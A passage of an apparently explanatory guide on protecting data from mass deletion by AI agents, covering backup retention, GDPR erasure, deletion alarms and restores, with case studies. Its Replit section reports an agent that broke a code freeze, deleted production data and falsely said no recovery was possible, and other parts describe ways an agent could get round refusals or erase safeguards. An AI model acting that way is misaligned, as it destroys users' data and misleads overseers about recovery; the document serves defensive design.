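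UniSuper's backups in Google Cloud Storage survived, even though they were in the same region as its private cloud, because they belonged to a different service and the private cloud's end date didn't apply to them. For this kind of loss, keeping the backups outside the private cloud mattered more than keeping them far away. TechSpot reported that UniSuper lost access to its backups, but Google said in a more detailed account that the deletion didn't affect them and that they helped speed up the restoration, along with third-party backup software.

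Even with the data, teams from both companies had to work around the clock for several days to rebuild the private cloud, its network and security settings, and the applications. TechSpot reports that UniSuper was back online on 15 May, 13 days after the outage began.

Google retired the tool, corrected the deletion behaviour and checked every other private cloud for the same problem. UniSuper could hardly have found the blank field itself, but customers can check for visible end dates, such as trial periods, fixed-term contracts and tags that set when a clean-up script deletes a resource. They can also ask the provider whether any resource has an end date that doesn't appear in the dashboard.

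### Good backups that expire on schedule

After an agent damages a table, every new backup contains the damage, and the last good backup eventually expires without any further harmful command. A sharp change in row counts or file sizes between consecutive backups may reveal the problem, but this check could miss gradual damage.

Keeping backups for a fixed period, such as 30 days, can also leave the company with none if the backup job stops working, because the old backups still expire. The company should therefore set a minimum number as well, for example by keeping every backup for 30 days and never removing the last seven. It should also keep the most recent backup that passed a restore test until a newer one passes. On AWS, the Recycle Bin adds some time because it also keeps snapshots that AWS Backup deletes, if they match a retention rule.

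### A test plan

An assessor can check all six operations in a disposable copy of the environment. The copy should be in a separate account, contain invented data and have the same protective settings as production. The agent's real credential may also work in production, so the assessor should create one that has the same permissions but works only in the copy.

| Operation | What to do with the agent's permissions | Passing result |
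|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Replace a file and change a database row | Staff can restore the old file and row |
| Shortening retention | Lower the recovery window and add a one-day expiry rule | The system refuses, or delays the change and alerts someone |
| Emptying the trash | Delete a file, then try to purge it | The system refuses the purge, and staff can restore the file |
| Destroying a key | Schedule the deletion of a key that encrypts a test backup | The system refuses, or staff receive an alert, recover the key and open the backup |
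| Deleting the parent | Delete the whole project or close the account | The system refuses, or staff can restore the application from a copy elsewhere |
| Letting good backups expire | Damage a table, then run backups on a shortened schedule until the last good one is due to expire | The system keeps the good backup, or alerts staff before removing it |

For each test, the assessor records the time, the system's response, who received an alert and whether the application could read the restored data. The assessor should delete the parent last, since that may remove everything else. Before restoring a Google Cloud project, the assessor should wait at least eight days, because an immediate restore would not reveal a loss like Arine's. Expiry rules may also take a day or more to run, so a file that is still there an hour later is weak evidence that it is protected.

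If the system refuses an operation, the assessor should find out whether the agent could use its permissions to get around the refusal, for instance by deleting a lien or granting itself another role. The tests are worth repeating whenever those permissions change.

### The cost to legitimate automation

These protections will break some scripts that work now. Many teams build a test environment every morning and destroy it every evening. A script that creates an Azure key vault with the same name each day will fail on the second day, because Azure reserves the deleted vault's name until the waiting period ends. Deleted Google Cloud projects count towards the customer's quota for 30 days, and closed AWS member accounts for up to 90. A team that creates a project for every test could reach its quota within a week.

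The simplest solution is to keep test environments in separate accounts with weaker protection. Random names avoid collisions, short waiting periods limit the cost, and the test credential can have the purge permission because everything in its account is disposable. Google suggests a shorter wait before destroying keys in development and testing than in production. The weaker settings become dangerous if someone copies real customer data into a test account, so the company should check for that regularly.

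In production, a company occasionally has good reason to purge data immediately. An employee might upload medical records to the wrong bucket, or a court might order the company to destroy a file. Soft deletion reduces the urgency, since nobody can read a soft-deleted file on Google Cloud without first restoring it. A full disk is a weaker reason, because buying more storage for a week usually costs far less than losing the wrong data.

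Immediate purging should not be an option on an ordinary delete command, because it can be selected by mistake, as happened when Atlassian's script ran in its permanent mode. A safer design has a separate purge command that accepts only a short list of named items and requires a permission that expires after an hour. An agent can prepare the list, but a person who knows the data should check it and run the command.

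## Erasing data on request while keeping recoverable copies

Companies rarely need to purge ordinary data immediately, but the law often requires them to erase personal data when someone asks. The longer deleted data stays recoverable, the longer it takes to complete an erasure request. If staff have 30 days to restore a record that an agent deleted by mistake, they can also restore a record for 30 days after deleting it at a customer's request.

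Tools built to erase data properly can also delete data that should be kept, and two of the largest losses described earlier happened this way. Google Music's pipeline deleted too many songs while carrying out a privacy policy. Atlassian's script had a permanent deletion mode because the law or a contract sometimes required it.

### How 30 days and 35 days become 65

Suppose a shop keeps soft-deleted rows for 30 days and nightly backups for 35. A customer asks for erasure on 1 March, and the shop soft-deletes the row that day. The last backup from before the request expires on 5 April, but later backups also contain the row until it is purged at the end of March, so copies of the data remain until early May.

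The row stays in the database, marked as deleted, until the purge on 31 March, and every nightly backup until then copies it. The last of these backups expires on 5 May, 65 days after the request. If staff take a month to act on the request, the last copy expires on 5 June.

Long-lived backups delay full erasure far more than the recovery window does. *Data deletion from backups* (2025), by the Polish data-protection consultancy ODO 24, describes a company that keeps daily backups for ten days and monthly ones for a year. After an erasure request, the daily copies of the person's data expire within ten days, but the monthly ones can remain for another year.

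The shop could cut its 65 days to 35 by leaving soft-deleted rows out of its backups. It would lose little protection, because if an agent deletes a row by mistake, earlier backups still contain it. However, many backup tools copy the whole database, so the shop might have to move soft-deleted rows to a separate database first.

### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, a principle called storage limitation. Under Article 17, people can have their data erased "without undue delay" on any of six grounds, including withdrawn consent and data that the organisation no longer needs. The EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators, lists all six in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026).

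The right to erasure also has five exceptions, including legal duties to keep data and the defence of legal claims. The ICO's *Right to erasure*, the British regulator's guidance on the UK's version of the GDPR, gives the example of a former employee who asks for everything to be erased. The employer can refuse because it has to report salary details to the tax authority.

SQLServerCentral, a website for database administrators, points out that Article 17 does not mention backups. The article therefore contains no exception for them. Article 32 requires organisations to be able to restore personal data quickly after an incident, so the regulation gives companies reasons both to keep backups and to erase data from them.

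In the UK, a company has one month to tell a person who requests erasure whether it has erased their data, or up to three months if the request is complex. The ICO suggests working to 28 days, which always falls within a calendar month. If a request arrives on 1 February and the company puts the data into a 30-day recovery window that day, it will purge the data on 3 March in a non-leap year, two days after the one-month deadline.

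Data is not yet erased when the recovery window starts. *Sletning af persondata*, by the Danish law firm Njord Law, explains that removing data from view but keeping it in the underlying system is not enough, because staff can reasonably restore it. However, the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, treats data as deleted if it is only waiting for the system to overwrite it and nobody can retrieve it by reasonable means. Njord Law adds that more sensitive data may need more thorough deletion, since someone might make a greater effort to recover it.

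### Where regulators differ on backups

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until a company overwrites it on an established schedule. Until then, the company must put the data "beyond use", which means not using the backup for any other purpose. The company must also be "absolutely clear" with people about what will happen to their data in backups.

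The idea is older than the GDPR. IAPP's *ICO issues guidance on deleting personal data* (2012), from an association of privacy professionals, reported that organisations no longer had to comply with data protection law for data that met four conditions. The organisation must not try to use the data in a way that could affect the person, must give no other organisation access, must protect the data, and must delete it permanently once it has the means. ICO's current guidance says only that keeping the backup may be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context.

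A team can easily break this rule by loading last night's backup into a test system to give developers or agents realistic data. The backup is then no longer just waiting to expire, and erased customers' records may be back in a database that many people can read.

*Sheet n°13* (2020), from the French regulator CNIL, advises software developers to erase data from backups too, or to find another way to ensure that a restore doesn't bring it back. According to ODO 24, the Danish regulator expects organisations to delete data from backups where this is technically possible, and otherwise to keep a register of what they must delete again after a restore.

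The Polish regulator, UODO, is stricter. Its *Usuwanie danych z kopii zapasowych systemów informatycznych* (2025) argues that storing a backup is a form of processing, so all the GDPR's rules apply to it. Article 17 contains no exception for backups that don't allow individual records to be deleted. UODO therefore says that companies should choose backup systems that do, and that they cannot refuse an erasure request because it would take too long. It quotes a suggestion from Poland's digital affairs ministry that staff could restore each backup, delete the record and make a new backup.

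If this took three hours per backup, 35 nightly backups would take 105 hours. It would also require a credential that can replace every backup, and a company should keep such a credential away from its agents. A lock that nobody can lift would prevent the replacement. ODO 24 concludes that companies must choose between keeping secure backups and following UODO's position. That is probably too pessimistic, since short locks and separate encryption keys for each person can reduce the conflict, though UODO's article discusses neither.

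The article's authority is also uncertain. It presents its view as the regulator's position, but the bulletin that published it, UODO (2025), warns that not all of its articles are official. According to ODO 24, the ministry's guide for financial technology companies gives different advice, accepting that a person's data can stay in a secure backup until the whole backup expires.

The table applies these positions to the shop whose last backup expires on 5 May.

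| Regulator | Can the shop wait until 5 May? | What else it should do |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Probably | Use the backups only for recovery, and tell the customer about them |
| France | Yes, if a restore cannot bring the data back | Plan how to keep the data out of a restored system |
| Denmark | Only if it cannot delete the row separately | Record the deletion and repeat it after a restore |
| Poland | No, on UODO's reading | Erase the row from the backups as well |

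In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Half of the responding regulators raised concerns about backups, according to the EDPB. Many organisations had no specific procedure for backups and waited for them to expire. These findings don't show how common the problem is across Europe, because each regulator chose which organisations to contact.

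The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable. It expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to restored systems as far as possible. However, it has not explained what "without undue delay" means for backups, and lists this as a subject for possible guidance. A company operating in several EU countries therefore cannot cite a Europe-wide rule that allows 35 days but not 65.

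The EDPB also describes one tool as "interesting". When the retention period for a person's data ends, the tool collects the data from every system and moves it to a separate system that employees cannot access. The organisation permanently erases it a month later. That month is much like a recovery window, so the EDPB does not seem to object to every delay. But the example concerns data that has reached a planned end date, and a person who has asked for erasure has a stronger claim to having it done quickly.

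Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines EDPB describes were far smaller and were for more basic failures. The Dutch regulator fined one organisation €6,000 for ignoring requests and having no method for handling them. The Finnish regulator fined a parking company €75,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. In July 2026, the French regulator fined the consultancy EXTIA €300,000 for failing to respect people's rights (CNIL, 2026). Certyneo's *300 000 € d'amende contre EXTIA pour non-respect du droit à l'effacement* reports that the case mainly concerned erasure.

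### When a court stops the purge

A court can also order a company to keep data it has promised to purge. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and argued that the deleted conversations might contain evidence.

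OpenAI normally purged deleted chats within 30 days. The order overrode that promise for users of the free and ordinary paid versions of ChatGPT, and for most companies that used OpenAI's API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

The general duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement Wang approved in October. OpenAI then returned to its 30-day schedule. It still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

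A longer recovery window leaves more deleted data within reach of a court. When the order took effect on 13 May, chats that users had deleted since mid-April could still have been waiting to be purged. With a seven-day window, most of those would already have been gone. Google lists legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain evidence from each other, among the uses for soft-deleted data.

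A purge job needs a way to exempt data that a court has ordered the company to keep, and only legal staff should be able to add or remove the exemption. If an agent could change exemptions, it might remove one to save storage, causing the company to destroy evidence, or add one that keeps personal data indefinitely without a reason.

### Repeating erasures after a restore

An erasure list records what a company has erased so that staff can erase it again after restoring an older backup. If the shop restores its database from 20 February, the customer who asked for erasure on 1 March will reappear. The shop can prevent this as follows:

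1. When it erases the customer, it adds the customer's internal number, the date and the request's reference to the list.
2. It stores the list separately from the database. Otherwise, restoring the database would also restore the February version of the list, without the March request.
3. It restores the backup to a system that customers, ordinary staff and agents cannot reach.
4. It repeats every erasure made since the backup and checks that the rows are gone.
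5. It opens the restored system for normal use.

This would satisfy the concern in CNIL's advice. *Right to erasure*, guidance from the British accountants' association ICAEW, says that erasing the person's data at the time of restoration "will likely suffice". This approach would not satisfy UODO, because the data stays in the backup until the backup expires. A thief who copied the backup could also read the data unless it was encrypted.

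The list should contain as little personal data as possible. ODO 24 describes the Danish approach as identifying the record without naming the person. An internal number still identifies someone as long as a backup can link it to a name, so the shop should protect the list and remove each entry once the last backup containing that person has expired.

If the erasure list identifies customers by internal number, restoring a backup can lead to erasing the wrong person's data. Suppose the newest backup ends at customer 5,000, and customer 5,001 joins after the backup and then asks for erasure. When staff restore the backup, the database may give the number 5,001 to the next new customer. If a nightly job later applies the whole list again, it will erase the new customer's data. Random identifiers avoid this, as does applying the old entries only once, before the system reopens.

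If an agent mistakenly uses the shop's erasure function to remove 10,000 customers, the function adds all 10,000 to the list. When staff restore the customers from a backup and apply the list, they delete them all again. Staff should therefore compare the list with the requests people actually made before applying it. If the shop received 40 requests in March, 10,000 new entries for that month would reveal the mistake.

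The opposite error is harder to notice. If an agent empties the list, the next restore brings back the data of people who asked for erasure. Ordinary credentials should therefore be able to add entries but not change or remove them. Datatilsynet's *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, a questionnaire for inspections, requires organisations to describe how they stop deleted data from returning with a backup and how they protect the logs of deletions that they need to run again.

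Rollbacks of an agent's work need the same check. If the shop erases a customer's data at 10:30 and at 11:00 a tool returns the database to its 10:00 state, the data comes back even though no one used a backup.

### One encryption key per person

In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) proposed a way to remove a file from backup tapes without writing to them. Their system encrypted each file with its own key before copying it to tape, so destroying the key made the file unreadable on every tape, including those stored off-site.

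A company can apply the same idea to individual customers by giving each one a key and using it to encrypt their name, address and messages before saving them in the database. The backups then contain only encrypted versions. When a customer asks for erasure, the company destroys that customer's key and does not have to search the backups or break a lock on them.

The company also has to back up the keys, since losing them would make everyone's data unreadable. But those backups still contain the key it has just destroyed. Boneh and Lipton dealt with this by encrypting the backed-up keys with a master key that changed regularly. Once the system discarded an old master key, nobody could recover a destroyed key from the backups encrypted with it.

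A simpler solution is to keep backups of the keys for a short time. If the company destroys a customer's key seven days after the request and keeps backups of its keys for another seven, the customer's data becomes unreadable everywhere after at most 14 days. The company can still keep backups of the data itself for a year. It can back up the keys often because the keys for 10,000 customers, at 32 bytes each, take up only 320 KB.

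This method works only on data that the company encrypted with the customer's key. It does not erase older backups or an unencrypted export made for a sales report. Search indexes and error logs may also contain the customer's name and address. Shared data is difficult too. A conversation between two customers belongs to both of them, so destroying one customer's key might remove messages that the other still needs. If the company has to keep an invoice for the tax authority, it should encrypt the invoice with a different key.

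Erasing data by destroying its key also works only if the encryption stays secure for as long as a copy exists. If someone breaks the encryption in ten years, a forgotten tape from this year could become readable again, so it is still worth deleting old backups on schedule.

The greatest danger is that an agent could empty the table of keys, making every customer's data unreadable at once, including the copies in locked backups. Cloud providers impose a waiting period before destroying a key, but this may not help, because many companies would store thousands of customer keys in their own table and use the provider's service only for the main key that encrypts them. Deleting rows from that table doesn't start the waiting period.

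The company therefore has to build the delay itself. An erasure request can disable the customer's key immediately, and a separate job can destroy it seven days later. If the company usually receives five requests a day, the job should stop and alert someone when it finds 500 keys due for destruction. Backups of the keys also need a lock, so that an agent with the live credential cannot destroy them. The lock should expire after a week so that the backups don't keep the keys of people who asked for erasure.

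### Shorter waits where they matter most

A company can also reduce the conflict by handling erasure requests separately from other deletions. Once staff have confirmed who made a request and that no exception applies, they have less reason to hold the data for 30 days in case of a mistake. The full 30-day window can still apply to deletions by agents, clean-up jobs and employees.

The identity check matters because an impostor could use an erasure request to destroy someone else's data. The ICO allows organisations to ask for more information if they doubt a requester's identity, but only for what they need. The deletion function should also look up the request in a register. If it accepted any command with the reason "customer request", an agent could skip the wait by typing those words.

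Particularly sensitive data, such as medical notes, could have shorter periods throughout. The table compares these options, with time counted from the day the company deletes the data or disables the key.

| Arrangement | Time to undo a mistake without a backup | Longest time the data stays readable |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day window, 35-day backups | 30 days | 65 days |
| The same, with deleted rows left out of backups | 30 days | 35 days |
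| Immediate purge of confirmed requests, 35-day backups | None for requests, 30 days for other deletions | 35 days for requests |
| 7-day window and 14-day backups for sensitive data | 7 days | 21 days |
| One key per person, with a 7-day wait and 7-day key backups | 7 days | 14 days |

For many companies, the third arrangement is the best place to start. It nearly halves the longest wait for people who ask for erasure, without shortening the time available to recover from mistakes. The fourth needs more care, because three weeks may not be long enough to discover a gradual loss. Google Music's users took a month to report theirs. A company that shortens the periods for medical notes should check every day that no notes have disappeared unexpectedly.

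These figures exclude the hosting provider's own copies, which can last up to 180 days at Google Cloud. A company should check how long its provider keeps copies before telling someone that every copy will be gone in 35 days.

### What people think deletion does

Interview studies suggest that many people have only a vague idea of what happens after they press delete. Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018), in *"If I press delete, it's gone"*, interviewed 22 people and held two focus groups with seven experts on data deletion. Some participants thought only about the screen and assumed that data was gone once it disappeared from view. Others knew, in varying detail, that servers were involved. Participants also preferred to control when data would expire rather than accept one general expiration period.

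In *"I feel stupid I can't delete..."*, Ramokapane, Rashid and Such (2017) interviewed 26 cloud storage users. Some had failed to delete data they wanted to remove, for reasons including confusing interfaces, a lack of information and an incomplete understanding of how the cloud worked. Both studies are small, so they are better evidence of which misunderstandings exist than of how common each one is.

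When data disappears from the screen, people may believe it is gone even though it is still within its recovery window and stored in 35 backups. The two Railway customers made the opposite mistake when they kept trying to delete volumes that were already in the 48-hour wait before deletion.

Railway's API supported this mistake by reporting the deleted volume's state as "READY", the same as for a healthy volume. meirelon first suspected a delay in updating the list, then guessed that the volume's missing link to a service was blocking the deletion. alfer-svg suspected a leftover record from a deleted environment. These explanations were plausible, and an agent given the same information could easily have reached them.

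alfer-svg also asked the agent in Railway's dashboard to remove the volume, typed the volume's name to confirm, and received a message that one resource had been removed, but the volume was still listed afterwards. The confusion ended only when Railway replied that the volume would disappear at around 16:35 UTC on 18 August.

### What an interface should say

The message should give dates and change at each stage, because people can't tell from the word "deleted" how long they can still restore the data. In the example below, a company holds a volume for 48 hours and keeps backups for 35 days.

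| Stage | Message to a person | Information for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | "Deleted. You can restore this until 18 August 2026, 16:35 UTC. After that, it will be permanently deleted." | State "pending purge", the purge time and the restore command |
| Purged, with backups remaining | "Permanently deleted. Backup copies will expire by 22 September 2026." | State "purged" and the date when the last backup expires |
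| Backups expired | "Permanently deleted, including backups." | State "erased" |

The purge time should include the time zone, since a colleague in another country who reads "tomorrow evening" as local time could act hours too late. The message should also name who can restore the data. If only an administrator can, telling an ordinary user "you can restore this" wastes time when the restore window is only two days.

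Agents need a separate field for the state because they may misread a sentence. The value "true" in Railway's reply meant that the system had accepted the command, but a program could take it to mean that the volume no longer existed. HTTP, which most of these interfaces use, already has a status code, 202, for a request that the server has accepted but not finished. Lists of volumes should show the same state and purge time, because a later agent may not have seen the first reply.

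The reply should not suggest a command to purge the data immediately, because an agent might treat it as the next step. For ordinary deletions, the reply can safely include the restore command. After a confirmed erasure request, it should instead say that the person asked for erasure and that only authorised staff can reverse it. Otherwise, an agent could notice that the customer's record is missing and restore it.

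Someone who has asked for erasure needs a different message. For the shop with a 30-day window and 35-day backups, it could read: "We have removed your data from normal use. We will delete it from our main database on 31 March. Backup copies, which we use only for recovery, will expire by 5 May." If the shop must keep an invoice, the message should mention that and give the reason. The message gives the person the information about backups that the ICO requires and commits the shop to dates that staff can check.

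Repeating a delete command should return the same purge time and change nothing. If each repetition restarted the wait before the purge, a customer who kept trying would keep postponing it. It would be worse if a second command skipped the wait, as in some trash folders, because an agent that thought its first attempt had failed would destroy the data by trying again.

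## Noticing a mass deletion and restoring the data

An agent that thinks its first delete command failed may send it again, so staff who discover a mass deletion should stop the agent before they repair anything. The work goes best in this order:

1. Raise the alarm, note the time and put one person in charge.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could read, and stop any jobs it started.
3. Suspend all pending purges and backup expiries.
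4. List the surviving copies with their dates, and open the most promising one.
5. Restore that copy beside the live system, not over it.
6. Compare the restored data with the live data.
7. Merge the two, keeping legitimate changes made since the copy.
8. Reopen the system and tell users what is still missing.

If the agent still has its credentials when staff restore the data, it can delete the data again. The best copy may also expire if staff spend two days comparing records before they suspend the purges.

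### Deletion-rate alarms

An alarm can alert engineers when a system deletes far more than usual. Google finds that engineers are often reluctant to set one up because the amount each user deletes varies so much. It suggests counting deletions across all users and choosing an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile (the level that 95% of past measurements don't exceed).

In 95% of hours, the customers of an invoicing service delete no more than 120 invoices between them. The alarm is set to go off at ten times that number, or 1,200 deletions an hour. The table shows several events added to an hour with 120 ordinary deletions.

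| Event | Deletions that hour | Does the alarm go off? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 120 | No |
| One customer clears out 900 old invoices | 1,020 | No |
| An agent deletes 40,000 invoices in a minute | 40,120 | Yes, after about two seconds |
| A faulty job deletes ten invoices a minute | 720 | No |

The harmless clear-out would probably have set off a per-customer alarm. The agent would finish long before anyone could respond to the global alarm, but if the system also refused further deletions at the threshold, the loss would stop at about 1,200 invoices.

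Catching the faulty job requires a different alarm, based on daily totals. If the service normally deletes up to 2,000 invoices a day, a threshold of ten times that, or 20,000, would miss the job's 14,400. Daily totals usually vary less than hourly ones, so a threshold of three times the normal level, or 6,000, may be practical. It would catch the job on its first day.

Counting deletions doesn't help when one command destroys everything, as in the PocketOS case, so deleting any production database, volume, bucket or encryption key should set off an alarm. The alarm should also include deletions made by standard processes, which Atlassian's monitoring missed.

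The alarm has to go off early enough for staff to respond and restore the data before the recovery window closes. If the window is seven days, staff could take three days to respond over a long weekend, and the restore takes two days, the alarm must go off within two days of the deletion. A weekly report would often be too late. If the window is 48 hours, the alarm has to reach somebody on duty within hours, including at weekends.

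### Stopping further losses

Closing the agent's window may not stop a script it left running or a clean-up job it scheduled. Staff should disable the agent's account, end its open sessions and stop any such scripts and jobs, then replace any other credentials the agent could read.

Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps, warns that replacing a database's credentials, such as its password, may leave customers unable to view its history from before the change, even within the recovery window. Pausing the agent before changing the password gives staff time to check for such effects.

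Staff should then pause everything that destroys old data, including purge jobs, expiry rules and any test routine that replaces yesterday's copy. Where the provider doesn't allow a pause, they should first restore the data that will expire soonest. They should also save the damaged system as it is, because it contains the newest legitimate records and perhaps a log of what happened. Someone must be responsible for restarting the purges, because erasure requests still have deadlines.

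### What the Replit agent got wrong

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit. He had declared a freeze and told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a database command that deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production at the time, so a mistake during development could destroy live data.

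The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data, that there were no automatic backups and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that Lemkin then found that the rollback worked.

The Stack (2025) noted that Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). The damage was smaller than some headlines implied. Lemkin described the project as a demo app, though it held real data, and estimated that he had lost around 100 hours of working time.

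A wrong answer like this can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. Someone who believes it may stop looking and let the recovery window close, or start rebuilding in the same database and overwrite what is left. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

Replit has since changed its rollback feature, and part of the agent's answer would now be correct. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database but never the production database. Production has a separate recovery feature, with a seven-day window by default. An agent that had learned about Replit from reports of Lemkin's case could make the opposite mistake by promising that a rollback would restore production.

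Staff should check in the storage system whether the data is recoverable, and not rely on the agent's answer. They should log in with an account the agent cannot use, list the backups and old versions, and open one. Replit now lets customers check quickly by browsing their database as it was at an earlier time, without changing the live data.

### Restoring beside the live system

When a Replit customer restores production to an earlier moment, the old data replaces the live data. The customer can then go further back but not forward again, so choosing the wrong time could lose good records. Restoring to a separate system avoids this risk and lets staff compare the two versions. The restored copy should not be able to send emails or run scheduled jobs, or it might send customers last week's invoices again.

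The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes how an engineer testing a new recovery script for GitLab, software for storing and managing code, accidentally overwrote the live data with an older backup. A programming error had changed the script's default target from the test system to production. About 22 hours of changes disappeared. Staff missed the early signs because they blamed the errors and slow pages on an unrelated surge in load.

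The university had a newer backup from minutes before the accident, but staff were unsure whether it was taken before or after the overwrite and needed about an hour to find out. By then, users had probably begun to repair their projects, and restoring again would have undone that work. So the university put the newer backup on a second system and asked users to copy across whatever they had lost.

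The script now has no default target, and the person running it has to type the target's name. An automated restore has nobody to type the name, so its credential should allow it to read backups and create test systems, but not to write to production.

### Merging old records with new ones

A shop's agent deletes 3,000 customer records at 10:00, and staff restore the 02:00 backup to a separate database alongside the live one. By 15:00 the shop has new customers and new orders, and some of the remaining customers have changed their addresses. Staff can compare the two databases by customer number.

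| In the 02:00 copy | In the live database | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Missing because of the agent | Restore with the original number |
| Present | Missing because of an erasure request or a deliberate deletion | Leave out |
| Present | Present but different | Keep the live version, unless the agent made the change |
| Missing | Present | Keep, because the customer joined after 02:00 |
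| Missing | Missing, but the customer joined after 02:00 and the agent deleted the record | Rebuild from logs, emails or payment records |

Staff need a log of who changed what so they can tell the agent's deletions from deliberate ones. They also have to restore customer records before any orders that refer to them, or the database may reject the orders. Research on selective undo suggests that reversing only some changes is hardest when somebody has since changed the same item.

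Lallo (2024), in *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024*, describes in unusual detail how a merge deleted data at Linear, which makes project-planning software. An engineer wrote a command to empty a new, unused table but included the word CASCADE, which made the database empty every linked table too. The command deleted comments, notifications and task descriptions. Several people had reviewed it without noticing the problem.

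Caches on users' devices and in front of the database hid Linear's data loss for about half an hour. Programs were already trying to update records that no longer existed, but Linear's monitoring classified the resulting warnings as normal delays. An alarm on table size would probably have gone off immediately.

Linear blocked all changes at 09:56, saved the damaged database and loaded a full backup from 04:47. The application was back at 10:48, but without five hours of users' work. Linear also had point-in-time recovery, which could have returned the database to 07:01, just before the faulty command. Nobody had tested it, so the team used the full backup because it often restored backups of that kind. This was a sensible choice under pressure, but it left more than two extra hours of changes to merge back in.

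The damaged database still contained a log of every change users had made, so Linear's engineers wrote a script to reapply those changes to the restored data. They first did a dry run that changed no data, one customer workspace at a time, and investigated the errors. Linear recovered over 99% of the lost data within 36 hours of the start of the incident.

The script skipped 4,136 changes because of conflicts. Some users had already rewritten a missing description, and Linear did not want to overwrite the new text. Others had changed items that somebody had since archived or deleted. Linear could not re-create accounts opened during those five hours, because it had no way to connect them to a login. It gave administrators a page listing what the script had failed to restore, so they could fix the rest themselves.

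Restoring a database can also disrupt the programs that use it. Linear's synchronisation service tracked its progress by storing the number of the last change it had sent, and it did not work properly when the numbers went backwards after the restore. Staff had to reset the service before updates reached users normally.

Before reopening fully, staff should check a sample of customers from every batch. An audit after Atlassian's restoration found that some data for 57 customers had been restored to too early a point in time, and Atlassian then recovered the missing data. The purges should stay suspended until these checks are done, because the copies they would destroy may still be needed.

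### Whether an agent should help

An agent can help restore the data by writing queries that compare two databases, grouping thousands of differences by cause and drafting a merge script, all much faster than a tired engineer could.

A restore involves a broken system, time pressure and several databases with similar names, all of which make another mistaken deletion more likely. An agent that helps with the restore should have read-only access to the restored copy and no access to production or the backups. It should also start in a new session, because the old one may still contain the assumption that caused the loss. Staff should keep the old session's record as evidence and compare it with the provider's logs.

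A person should review and run every command that writes data. Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, now works this way with Terraform. At the end of his recovery, he had to delete a temporary, empty database without confusing it with the restored one, a task especially unsuitable for an agent.

### GitLab's missing backups

None of this helps if the backups don't exist. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how the company, which hosts code on GitLab.com, discovered this during an emergency. A database replica had fallen behind, and an engineer had to empty its data folder to rebuild it. Late in the evening, the engineer mistakenly emptied the folder on the main database server instead. They stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

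The team then looked for a copy to restore.

| Copy | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Replica | Staff had already emptied it to rebuild it |
| Daily export to S3 | The bucket was empty |
| Azure disk snapshots | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Extra snapshot an engineer had taken by hand | Usable, and about six hours old |

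Every daily export had stopped with an error because it used a program from PostgreSQL 9.2 on a 9.6 database. The system sent emails about each failure, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. Staff hadn't turned on the Azure snapshots because they assumed the other backups were enough. GitLab concluded that restores weren't tested because no one was responsible for the backups.

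The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer happened to want fresh data for a load test that afternoon. Without the snapshot, GitLab would have lost nearly a day of changes instead of only those made after 17:20. GitLab still estimated that it had lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code survived because it was stored separately, and GitLab later used it to re-create the missing projects in a basic form.

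Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test system used cheap, slow disks. The test copy lacked webhooks, the settings that send automatic messages to other programs, because GitLab removed them from test data to avoid sending messages by accident. Staff had to recover the webhooks from the original snapshot. They also raised the database's counters by 100,000 so that new records could not reuse numbers assigned during the lost hours, which other systems might still have stored.

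An alarm that depends on a failure message can fail, as GitLab's emails did. Google recommends an alarm that goes off when a success message doesn't arrive. GitLab's *2021-07-28* (2021) contains an example, an email warning that a restore test had not reported success for a day. The person who posted it received such warnings regularly, which is a risk because people tend to ignore an alarm that goes off too often.

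### Gmail's rehearsed restore

On 27 February 2011, some Gmail users logged in and found their accounts empty. Treynor (2011), in *Gmail back soon for everyone*, reported that the problem affected 0.02% of users and explained that a faulty update to Google's storage software had deleted several copies of their mail. Google also kept copies on tape, which the fault could not affect because the tapes were offline.

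Google had never used the tapes for a large restore of live customer data, but it had simulated one many times, so staff could estimate how long the work would take. By Google's account, they recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated time and restored all the accounts within several hours of it.

The estimates Google gave users were less accurate. IEEE Spectrum (2011) reported that Google first promised a solution by Monday night and then would not confirm that everyone would have their mail back by Wednesday evening. Google may have been judging itself against a later, internal estimate. Treynor announced late on Wednesday that the vast majority of accounts should be back to normal. Google now thinks four days may be too long and uses 24 hours as a starting point for how long users will tolerate waiting.

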